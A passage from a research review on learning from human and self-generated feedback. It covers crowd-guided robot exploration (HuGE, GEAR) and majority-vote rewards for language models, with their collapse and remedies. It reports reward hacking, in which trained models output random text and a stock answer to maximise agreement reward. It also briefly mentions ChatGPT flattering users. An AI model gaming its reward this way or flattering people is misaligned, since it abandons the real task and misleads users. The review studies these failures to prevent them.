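| α = 0 (ranking ignored) | 28 | 28 |
| α = 1 | 12 | 38 |
| α = 3 | 8 | 175 |

The wrong ranking never reduces a square's chance to zero, so the agent gets there eventually. But it would get there sooner with no ranking at all, and trusting the ranking more makes the delay much longer. In a long maze with many squares that people underrate, the delay could be so long that the agent is effectively stuck.

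Torne and colleagues tested random errors, which are less harmful than a mistake that everyone shares. On a simulated floor with four rooms, they had software answer the questions and added noise of about 1 to its distance estimates, for a journey of about 1.6. The learned ranking had three peaks, only one at the goal. HuGE explored around all three and reached the goal, but took longer than with accurate answers. The researchers argue that an agent maximising the same ranking could have stopped at a wrong peak.

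### Against the same kind of feedback as a reward

The main comparison covers six simulated tasks: the four rooms, a larger maze, pushing a puck around walls, opening three things in a kitchen, stacking three blocks, and assembling a small castle from four pieces. Software answered the questions using a formula for each task. The table gives the distance left to the goal, averaged over four runs, in units that differ between tasks.

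| Task | HuGE | Comparisons used as reward | Formula used as reward | Imitation without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

HuGE clearly beat the agents that used comparisons as a reward, but the reason probably varies by task. In the maze, PPO succeeded with the exact reward formula and failed with a reward learned from comparisons, so the learned reward was at fault. In stacking and castle-building, PPO failed even with the exact formula, so cleaner feedback wouldn't have helped.

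The methods also differ in more than how they use the feedback. HuGE learns by imitation, while the agents with a learned reward were trained with PPO and had a smaller policy network and a reward model that wasn't given the goal as an input. A fairer test would give both agents the same ranking and, as far as possible, the same learner. The last column is more informative because it shows HuGE's own learner without the guidance. That learner failed on every task, so the guidance clearly matters.

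In the simulated kitchen, 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, recruited from the research team's acquaintances, guided the agent. They gave 2,678 answers, and each person took less than two minutes on average to answer a batch of 30. The agent learned better from their answers than from the software's, and better than from 1,670 answers given by four people. The larger crowd's advantage over the four may come from its extra answers rather than its variety.

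Feedback can also stop partway through training. In the four rooms, the agent had only got as far as the second room when the ranking stopped learning, and it still reached the goal, though it took much longer. An open crowd that loses interest, as Cobot's users may have done, would therefore be less of a problem for HuGE than for a system that needs live approval.

According to the paper, a single person guided each of the tests on real robots, although MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* links those tests to the 109 volunteers. One robot arm learned to pick up and place socks from about 130 answers over 20 or 30 hours (the paper gives both figures). Learning to draw the letter U took 150 answers and 6 hours. Both policies started from five imperfect human demonstrations, which is a considerable head start. In simulation, five demonstrations alone brought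 a stacking robot to within 1.91 of the goal, closer than any of the unaided methods except HuGE.

### Getting back to where the agent was

HuGE assumes that someone or something resets the robot after each attempt. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, removed the resets and found that HuGE often chose states the agent couldn't reach from its current position, so the agent got trapped. Their extension, GEAR, estimates from past experience which states the robot can reach, and uses the crowd's ranking only to choose among those. If it finds no reachable states, the robot moves at random.

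GEAR was also tested on real robots with a real crowd, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room with 453 answers from 40 workers over eight hours. An arm learned to push an object across a table with 200 answers from 22 workers in one hour, plus an occasional nudge when the object got stuck in a corner. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations.

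Returning to an earlier state is much harder for a walking robot. Balsells and colleagues caution that their estimate of what is within reach is valid only for a small set of quasistatic systems, roughly those in which momentum hardly matters. Momentum matters for a robot in mid-stride, so to return to that state it has to recover the right speeds as well as the right pose, and random motor commands from there would probably knock it over. None of the HuGE or GEAR tasks involves balancing on legs.

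The claim that wrong answers only cause delay also depends on the imitation learner. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) showed that the learner isn't guaranteed to converge to the best policy in a wide class of environments that involve chance. In these environments, an action that came before a success wasn't necessarily a good choice. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proved that the method reaches the best policy in deterministic environments and comes close in nearly deterministic ones. Both results concern finite environments and ignore the errors of real networks. Most simulated robots are nearly deterministic, but a real robot with slipping feet may not be.

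### Walking as a destination

A gait is a continuing movement, so no single state completes it, but a distant place can serve as the goal instead. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) suggests that someone training a legged robot could repeatedly pick the state in which it has moved furthest forward. In this method, HuGE's closest forerunner, the person supplies only the goal. The method learns from the robot's own experience how many time steps separate any two states, and penalises the robot for the number of steps remaining to the goal. It learned simulated locomotion from 100 synthetic choices, and a real robotic hand turned a valve after 10 human choices.

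HuGE's ranking makes better use of each answer because it also applies to states that nobody has judged. In the four rooms, Torne and colleagues needed 40% to 59% fewer answers with HuGE than with the older method.

An agent with a distant goal fails if it stands still, whatever the judges think of it. But the goal doesn't specify how the agent should move. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) trained a simulated humanoid to reach a target without human guidance. With a four-layer network, the humanoid fell or threw itself at the target. With 16 layers, it walked there upright. In a maze, a humanoid with a 256-layer network got over a wall by folding forward and levering itself across. People who only compare how close two states are to the target would have no reason to mark down any of these movements, so a designer who cares about the gait needs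 another way to judge it.

Their learner also outperformed several others, including the imitation method that HuGE uses, on eight of ten tasks. Better learners may therefore need less guidance from a crowd. But Wang and colleagues didn't test HuGE itself, and a fair comparison would combine the crowd's ranking with the newer learner.

### How bad can the guidance be?

People's answers can be less accurate than random ones. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two sets of human comparisons of a simulated hand turning a pen, 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the task's true reward. Some of these answers may be reasonable disagreements with the reward formula. But if people are wrong more often than right about which state is closer to the goal, HuGE will explore the wrong places first, as in the maze.

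Using people's answers to set the reward as well as to direct exploration loses the protection that comes from using them only for exploration. *SENIOR* (2025) trains a reward model on people's preferences and also steers exploration towards states they prefer. On a task with a door lock, this soon concentrated the robot's exploration around the lock, which the comparison method hardly visited. But when 10% of the answers were wrong, performance got much worse.

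*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) only partly separates directing exploration from setting the reward. People compare intermediate goals, and their answers set the reward for the policy that chooses these goals, while a second policy learns to reach them. People may favour intermediate goals close to the final one, which the robot can't reach early in training, so *MENTOR* limits how far ahead the next goal can be and adjusts the limit as the robot improves. The limit could also help when the crowd's ranking is misleading, but the first policy still maximises a reward set by the crowd and could settle on the wrong intermediate goal.

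### Guidance from elsewhere

An agent can also treat feedback as information about its policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this idea to work from 2013 and to COACH, a 2017 algorithm that treats praise as a sign that an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour. This would explain why people stop praising an agent once it has learned what they like, since its good actions are no longer better than usual. In *CueLearner* (2025), a person indicates how an action should change, and a second policy learns to give the same advice in new situations. The advice steers the agent towards useful experience, and the environment supplies the reward.

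Some methods keep the separation but replace the crowd with a model. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) has a large pretrained model choose the most promising state to return to from those already discovered. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SOAR, in which a vision-language model proposes tasks for a robot and detects success, while the robot learns by imitation. When a robot fails at a task it can't yet do, the paper's own method relabels the attempt as a success at whatever the robot did accomplish. Using a model removes the wait for people to answer, but the risk of shared mistakes remains.

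Language models can also get stuck when they explore too little. On a hard mathematics problem, a model may try the same wrong approaches every time and never earn a reward. *POPE* (2026) shows the model the opening of a correct solution, often written by a person, and lets it continue from there. Even a short opening can make a correct answer much more likely, so the model can earn a reward and learn from it. Training the model to copy the full solutions was less effective.

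## Language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally needs the correct answers, because the language model gets a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other. When nobody knows the answers, the model can answer each question many times, and its most frequent answer is used as the correct one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers.

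The software samples 64 answers to a question and finds the most frequent one. Every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Suppose 30 of the 64 answers are "12", 20 are "15" and the other 14 are scattered. The model then becomes more likely to say "12", whether or not that is right. The training algorithm is GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. To save computation, the model learns from only 32 of the 64 answers.

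The method works surprisingly well. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. AIME 2024 is a set of hard problems from an American school competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
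| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Alibaba makes the Qwen models and Meta makes the Llama models. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The gains were much smaller on science than on mathematics. A few of the other models tested barely improved on AIME 2024, and Mistral-Nemo got slightly worse. But training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of questions also improved its answers to the others, so it hadn't just memorised its own majority answers.

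### A rising reward and falling accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer with nearly the same method. They used three training sets and tested the model on competition problems outside all three. On two of the sets, about 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems, the majority reward led to about the same peak accuracy as a reward based on the true answers.

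With a third problem set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first and roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving slowly. The peak was about 75% of that model's final accuracy. The MATH-trained model also collapsed if it went through its problems more than twice.

The reward for agreeing with the majority jumped just as accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found essentially random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. They suggest checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, so that training can be stopped before this happens. This works, but it means the method still needs some known answers.

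### Full reward for ignoring the question

The majority reward measures only agreement. If 70% of a model's answers to a typical question match its most frequent answer, its average reward is 0.70, even if the most frequent answer is always right. A model that ignores the question and always gives the same answer earns 1.00, the same as a model that is always right. Any real model whose answers to some questions still vary earns less than either.

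Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could earn a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where they trained several models on 1,024 questions and rewarded answers that matched the model's own majority. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, but after 500 steps it collapsed towards a single output. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on an extra trillion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, made lasting gains in both mathematics and science.

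The reasoning that precedes the answer has no effect on the reward. Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether each model's reasoning supported its final answer. Even when trained on true answers, the Llama model often reached correct answers to mathematics problems through reasoning that didn't justify them, and it learned little that carried over to new problems. If a model's answers already depend only loosely on its reasoning, it presumably has less to unlearn before it can give the same answer every time.

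A language model that repeats one answer resembles a robot that stands still, but the robot gets stuck before it has learned to walk, while the model first improves and then loses what it has learned. Repetition therefore isn't an easy behaviour in the strict sense of one that training finds early. Its cause is also clearer, because the majority reward scores repetition higher than the honest but uncertain answers it replaces, whereas the robot's standing still could be a failure to explore.

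With GRPO, the model is also unlikely to recover. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, none is better than average, and the question produces no update.

### Why a small lead grows

The simplest case has two possible answers and three samples per question. If each sample is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 35% at p = 0.4 and 65% at p = 0.6, so the majority vote favours the more likely answer more strongly than a single sample does.

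When each sample has a probability p = 0.4 of being right, a right answer is rewarded with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, the chance that at least one of the other two samples is also right. A wrong answer is rewarded with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, the chance that at least one of the other two is also wrong. Wrong answers get a higher average reward, so training makes them more common.

In general, the difference between the two average rewards is 2p − 1. A basic policy gradient method multiplies this difference by p(1 − p), because an update has little effect on a model that is already nearly certain:

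average push towards the right answer = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Let p be the probability that the model gives the right answer. With a step size of 1, the average update changes the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by −0.048 at p = 0.4, zero at p = 0.5 and +0.048 at p = 0.6. Starting from p = 0.4, one average update lowers p to 0.389, where the next change is larger, at −0.053. The downward push is strongest at p = 0.21 and fades as p approaches zero.

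Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, proved the same for GRPO with any odd group size of three or more. p tends to 0 if it starts below one half and to 1 if it starts above. The proof follows the average update and ignores sampling noise. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the samples, for example with 30% if every wrong answer has a smaller share.

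If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, taking a majority vote over more samples won't correct it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, voting lowers accuracy on most hard science problems. It also tested two ways to identify these problems from a few samples, using either how often the samples agree or how uncertain the model is about each word. Neither worked, so a designer can't rely on them to remove the questions on which voting does harm.

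### The early race

When two answers start out almost equally likely, luck can decide which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three small models on multiple-choice questions with ten options, usually one question at a time, until one letter reached a probability of 95%. They found that the winner is usually settled much earlier, in a short period when a few lucky samples can still change which letter leads. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the winning letter did not change on any of the 1,792 questions that had settled on one.

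If updates to one answer affected the others only through the vote, the runner-up would win whenever accumulated sampling noise exceeded the leader's initial advantage. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the step size. If the advantage equals one standard deviation, the runner-up wins 16% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the standard deviation, so the same advantage equals two standard deviations and the runner-up wins about 2% of the time.

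Luck can help when the initial leader is wrong. Of the 500 questions used with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 113 had a wrong leader and a correct runner-up. A larger step size would make the runner-up more likely to win on these questions, but it would also make correct leaders more likely to lose.

In a real network, the answers also share parameters, so training that makes an unpopular answer less likely can also make one of the two leading answers less likely. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate each race between the leading answers. The simulations predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Smaller training steps reduce the noise but not the side effects, so the initial leader can lose however small the steps are.

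### Why more questions can cause collapse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but that with 512 or more, models consistently learned to exploit the reward. The explanation so far, in which a model settles on its own most popular answer to each problem separately, doesn't show why the number of problems would matter or why a model would give the same answer to every problem.

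Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by comparing how fast two kinds of parameters change. Some parameters mostly affect one question, while others shift the answers to all questions in the same direction, such as toward one number. With N questions, each question's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameters receive a signal from every question.

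Suppose a model favours A on half the questions and B on the other half, each with a probability of 0.6. The two halves push the shared parameters in opposite directions by 0.048 each, so the pushes cancel. Then a few chance samples shift the model slightly towards A on every question. The probability of A rises to 0.65 on the A-leaning questions, where the push grows to 0.068, and the probability of B falls to 0.55 on the B-leaning questions, where the push shrinks to 0.025. The push towards A is now stronger, so the shared preference for A grows.

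If the questions start at 0.9 instead, a similar shift takes the A-leaning ones to 0.92 and the B-leaning ones to 0.88. The push towards B (0.080) is then stronger than the push towards A (0.062), which undoes the shift. With three samples per question, questions with probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79 amplify a shared preference, and more decided questions dampen it. The preference grows as long as the amplification is stronger than the dampening on average, so a mostly decided set can still collapse, but only if it contains many more questions.

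Individual questions become decided as training continues, which ends the danger. But with more questions, each one takes longer to become decided, and the shared preference has more time to grow. Ding derives an approximate limit on the number of questions:

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(0.096 / F))

Here λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each question, F is the initial push and 0.096 is the largest possible push. The 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ at 0.1 and initial probabilities of 0.62, the limit is about 500 questions, and simulations gave 536. With initial probabilities of 0.75, the limit rises to roughly 10,000. If every question starts above 0.79, the simplified model never collapses.

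Ding also tested the idea on a small network that predicted whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network collapsed more often when it trained on more problems or started out less certain. In a second version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the network's preference, so it could not favour one answer for every input. This version never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding added a shared preference back in, which is good evidence that the shared preference causes it.

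The theory was less good at forecasting. From measurements of the network before training, it correctly predicted in 71% of cases whether most runs would collapse, and when it was wrong, it usually underestimated the risk of collapse. One reason is that λ is fixed in the theory, while a real network's connections between questions change as it learns.

Ding's account may also help explain why the first results were so good. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and MATH-500 has 500, while Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed on a set of more than 17,000. But the experiments also differed in length and other settings, so the number of problems may not be the only cause.

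### Why wrong votes can still teach

A language model trained to agree with its own majority answers can become more accurate than those answers were. Before training, the majority of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. After training, the model's single answers were right 83.4% of the time. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model could at best learn to give its initial majority answer every time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it exceeds this limit because its parameters are shared across questions, so training on questions with correct votes also teaches it how to answer the others.

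GRPO adds up the updates from a batch of questions before it changes the model. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. The vote was wrong on 76 questions in the first batch, but the combined update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

This works because the errors point in different directions. Suppose a batch has 200 correct votes and 56 wrong ones, each with an update of length 1. If the wrong updates point in random directions, their sum has a length of about √56, or 7.5. If each correct update contributes 0.15 in a direction they all share, which is about what the measurements imply for Qwen3-4B, their combined contribution is 30. If all 56 wrong updates pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of 56, which is more than the correct votes' 30.

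Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels. They scored the direction of the resulting update from 1 (the same as with true labels) to −1 (the opposite). Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that rewarded short wrong answers and penalised long correct ones lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 31% by that rule made it negative. Updates based on the majority vote scored about 1 on all five models they measured.

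A wrong majority vote also produces fewer wrong rewards than one might expect. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the correct answer twice, the same wrong answer three times, and five other wrong answers once each. The majority vote wrongly rewards the three matching answers and gives the two correct ones nothing, but it is right to give the other five nothing. For Qwen3-1.7B, the vote and the true label gave different rewards to only 7.5% of the answers.

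After 20 steps in the full training runs, the majority reward had raised Qwen3-4B's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, and true labels had raised it by 26.2. The difference was larger for the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority reward and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on the majority reward mostly made the model give its most common answer on the first try, while training on true labels also corrected that answer on more of the questions where it had been wrong.

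Wilson and colleagues' results are in some tension with Ding's theory, in which a shared error grows until it dominates. But their runs were short, and over the nine steps they examined in detail, the errors already added up slightly faster than random ones would. Both accounts could be right if shared errors are negligible early in training and dominate later.

### When exploration prevents lock-in

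Giving rare answers a bonus can stop a model from settling on a single answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large the bonus must be for a single question. Suppose 7 of a model's 8 samples give the same answer. The majority reward gives each of those 7 samples 1 more than the eighth. The bonus is a coefficient c times −ln(share), where the share is the fraction of samples that gave the same answer. The eighth sample gets c × ln 8 and the others get c × ln(8/7), a difference of c × ln 7, or about 1.95c. The bonus therefore outweighs the majority reward if c is above 1/1.95, or about 0.51.

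GRPO complicates this because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Seven rewards of 1 and one of 0 have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division increases the majority answer's lead from 1 to about 3. If the bonus is added before the division, it is scaled by the same factor and the threshold for c remains 0.51. If it is added afterwards, c has to exceed 1.55 to move a model away from an answer it has nearly settled on, and about 1.4 to keep a model with varied answers from settling.

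Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that half the initial votes were wrong. Without a bonus, the model ended training giving one answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of the problems on which it had started out undecided. With c at 0.6, adding the bonus before the division reduced this share to at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division made little difference (62% to 77%).

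| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.6, added before the division |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that were right | 48% | 37% |
| Problems with at least one right answer in 32 | 56% | 71% |
| Right answers when another model chose from 32 | 53% | 57% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available, but the model gave them less often on the first try. When a separate model chose the best of 32 answers, training with the bonus did better than majority training alone, but the untrained model did best, at 60%. On these deliberately difficult problems, someone who already had a good way to choose between answers would have done better not to train on the vote.

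A bonus that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang proved for a single question that such a bonus leaves the answers' average order of popularity unchanged. It can stop the most popular answer from displacing all the others, but it doesn't favour the runner-up when the runner-up is correct. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the answers more random, does even less. In their analysis, it changes how fast a model settles on one answer but not whether it does.

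Ding tried a different bonus, for using all the answers equally often across the batch. It stopped the small network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had moved to another shared pattern, which used both answers equally often but was unrelated to the digits.

### Remedies that change the voters

Since the trouble comes from a model judging itself, several methods bring in a different judge. Co-rewarding uses reworded versions of the questions, or a copy of the model that changes slowly, to supply the answers that the model has to match. Yang and colleagues' method, Co-RL, trains two separate models together and rewards each for matching the other's majority. In the version labelled Co-RL+ below, the models come from different families and one of them sees reworded questions. Yang and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems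 and averaged their scores over seven tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Model | Untrained | Own majority (TTRL) | Co-rewarding-II | Co-RL+ | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

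The plain majority reward nearly matched true labels on the two smallest models and trailed them by 1 to 3 points on the two larger ones. Co-rewarding did better than the plain majority only on the larger models. Co-RL+ had the highest average on all four models, including against true labels, but it beat true labels by less than 1 point on three of them.

These scores make the plain majority reward look safer than it is. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 with Co-RL than when trained on their own votes, because that training had collapsed. The table's TTRL scores presumably come from before the collapse.

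Training two models on each other's majority votes can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose one is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.2 on the rest, and the other has the opposite strengths. If each trains on its own votes, it ends up right on only half the questions. The theory predicts that, with two possible answers and equal learning rates, models trained on each other's votes both converge on the right answer whenever their probabilities of being right add up to more than 1. Here the sum is 1.1 on every question, so both models would end up right on all of them.

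Under the same rule, a good model can learn a mistake from a bad one. A model that is right with probability 0.6 would have reached the right answer alone. If it is paired with a model at 0.3, their probabilities sum to 0.9, which is below 1, and both end up wrong. In practice, weaker partners were still useful. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.4 when it trained together with the 3B model, compared with 54.9 on its own votes. When the 3B model only supplied the votes, the 7B model reached 55.8.

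Pairing models from different families worked better than pairing two copies of the same model. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29% to 31% of problems in pairs from different families, compared with 19% to 25% in identical pairs. Training two models takes twice the computation, but Co-RL also did better than TTRL when Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same total computation.

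Other remedies check more than the final answer. Zhang and colleagues stop the model at several points in its reasoning and test which of the sampled final answers it then rates most likely. Reasoning earns more reward when these intermediate results consistently favour the answer it ends with. Llama-3.2-3B trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with true labels. Since the reward still comes from the model's own estimates, a confident mistake could earn a high reward.

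*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't keep gaining votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses all the sampled answers to estimate the reward, because a majority vote discards anything the minority got right. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the samples and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. According to the survey, such safeguards still depend on the model's own answers, whereas an outside tool can supply information the model doesn't have.

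Preparing the model beforehand can also help. Rahman and colleagues first trained a Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked-out reasoning. A majority reward then improved the model, but it didn't when the same problems came with only the final solutions. The gains were larger if the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. This preparation gives the model better votes to learn from, but it doesn't remove the incentive to repeat one answer.

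### A crowd made of copies

Sampling 64 answers from one model is more like asking one judge 64 times than asking 64 judges. The samples are independent draws, so Condorcet's theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, but where the model is usually wrong, more samples make the majority more likely to be wrong. People also share mistakes, for instance when they all watch a robot from the same bad angle. But they know different things, so a larger crowd can add knowledge, while more samples from one model only give a more precise estimate of the answer it gives most often.

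Training the model can also change the majority vote, because the agent and the voters are the same model. Human judges can be influenced too, as ChatGPT's flattery of its users showed, but if most of them want a robot to walk, they will still want that after it learns to stand still.

A designer could stop a language model from influencing its own reward by collecting all the votes before training starts. Wilson and colleagues tried this and found that the old votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but much less useful for training. Fresh votes improve as the model improves, so the model can surpass its initial majority. The same feedback later lets it earn full reward by repeating itself.
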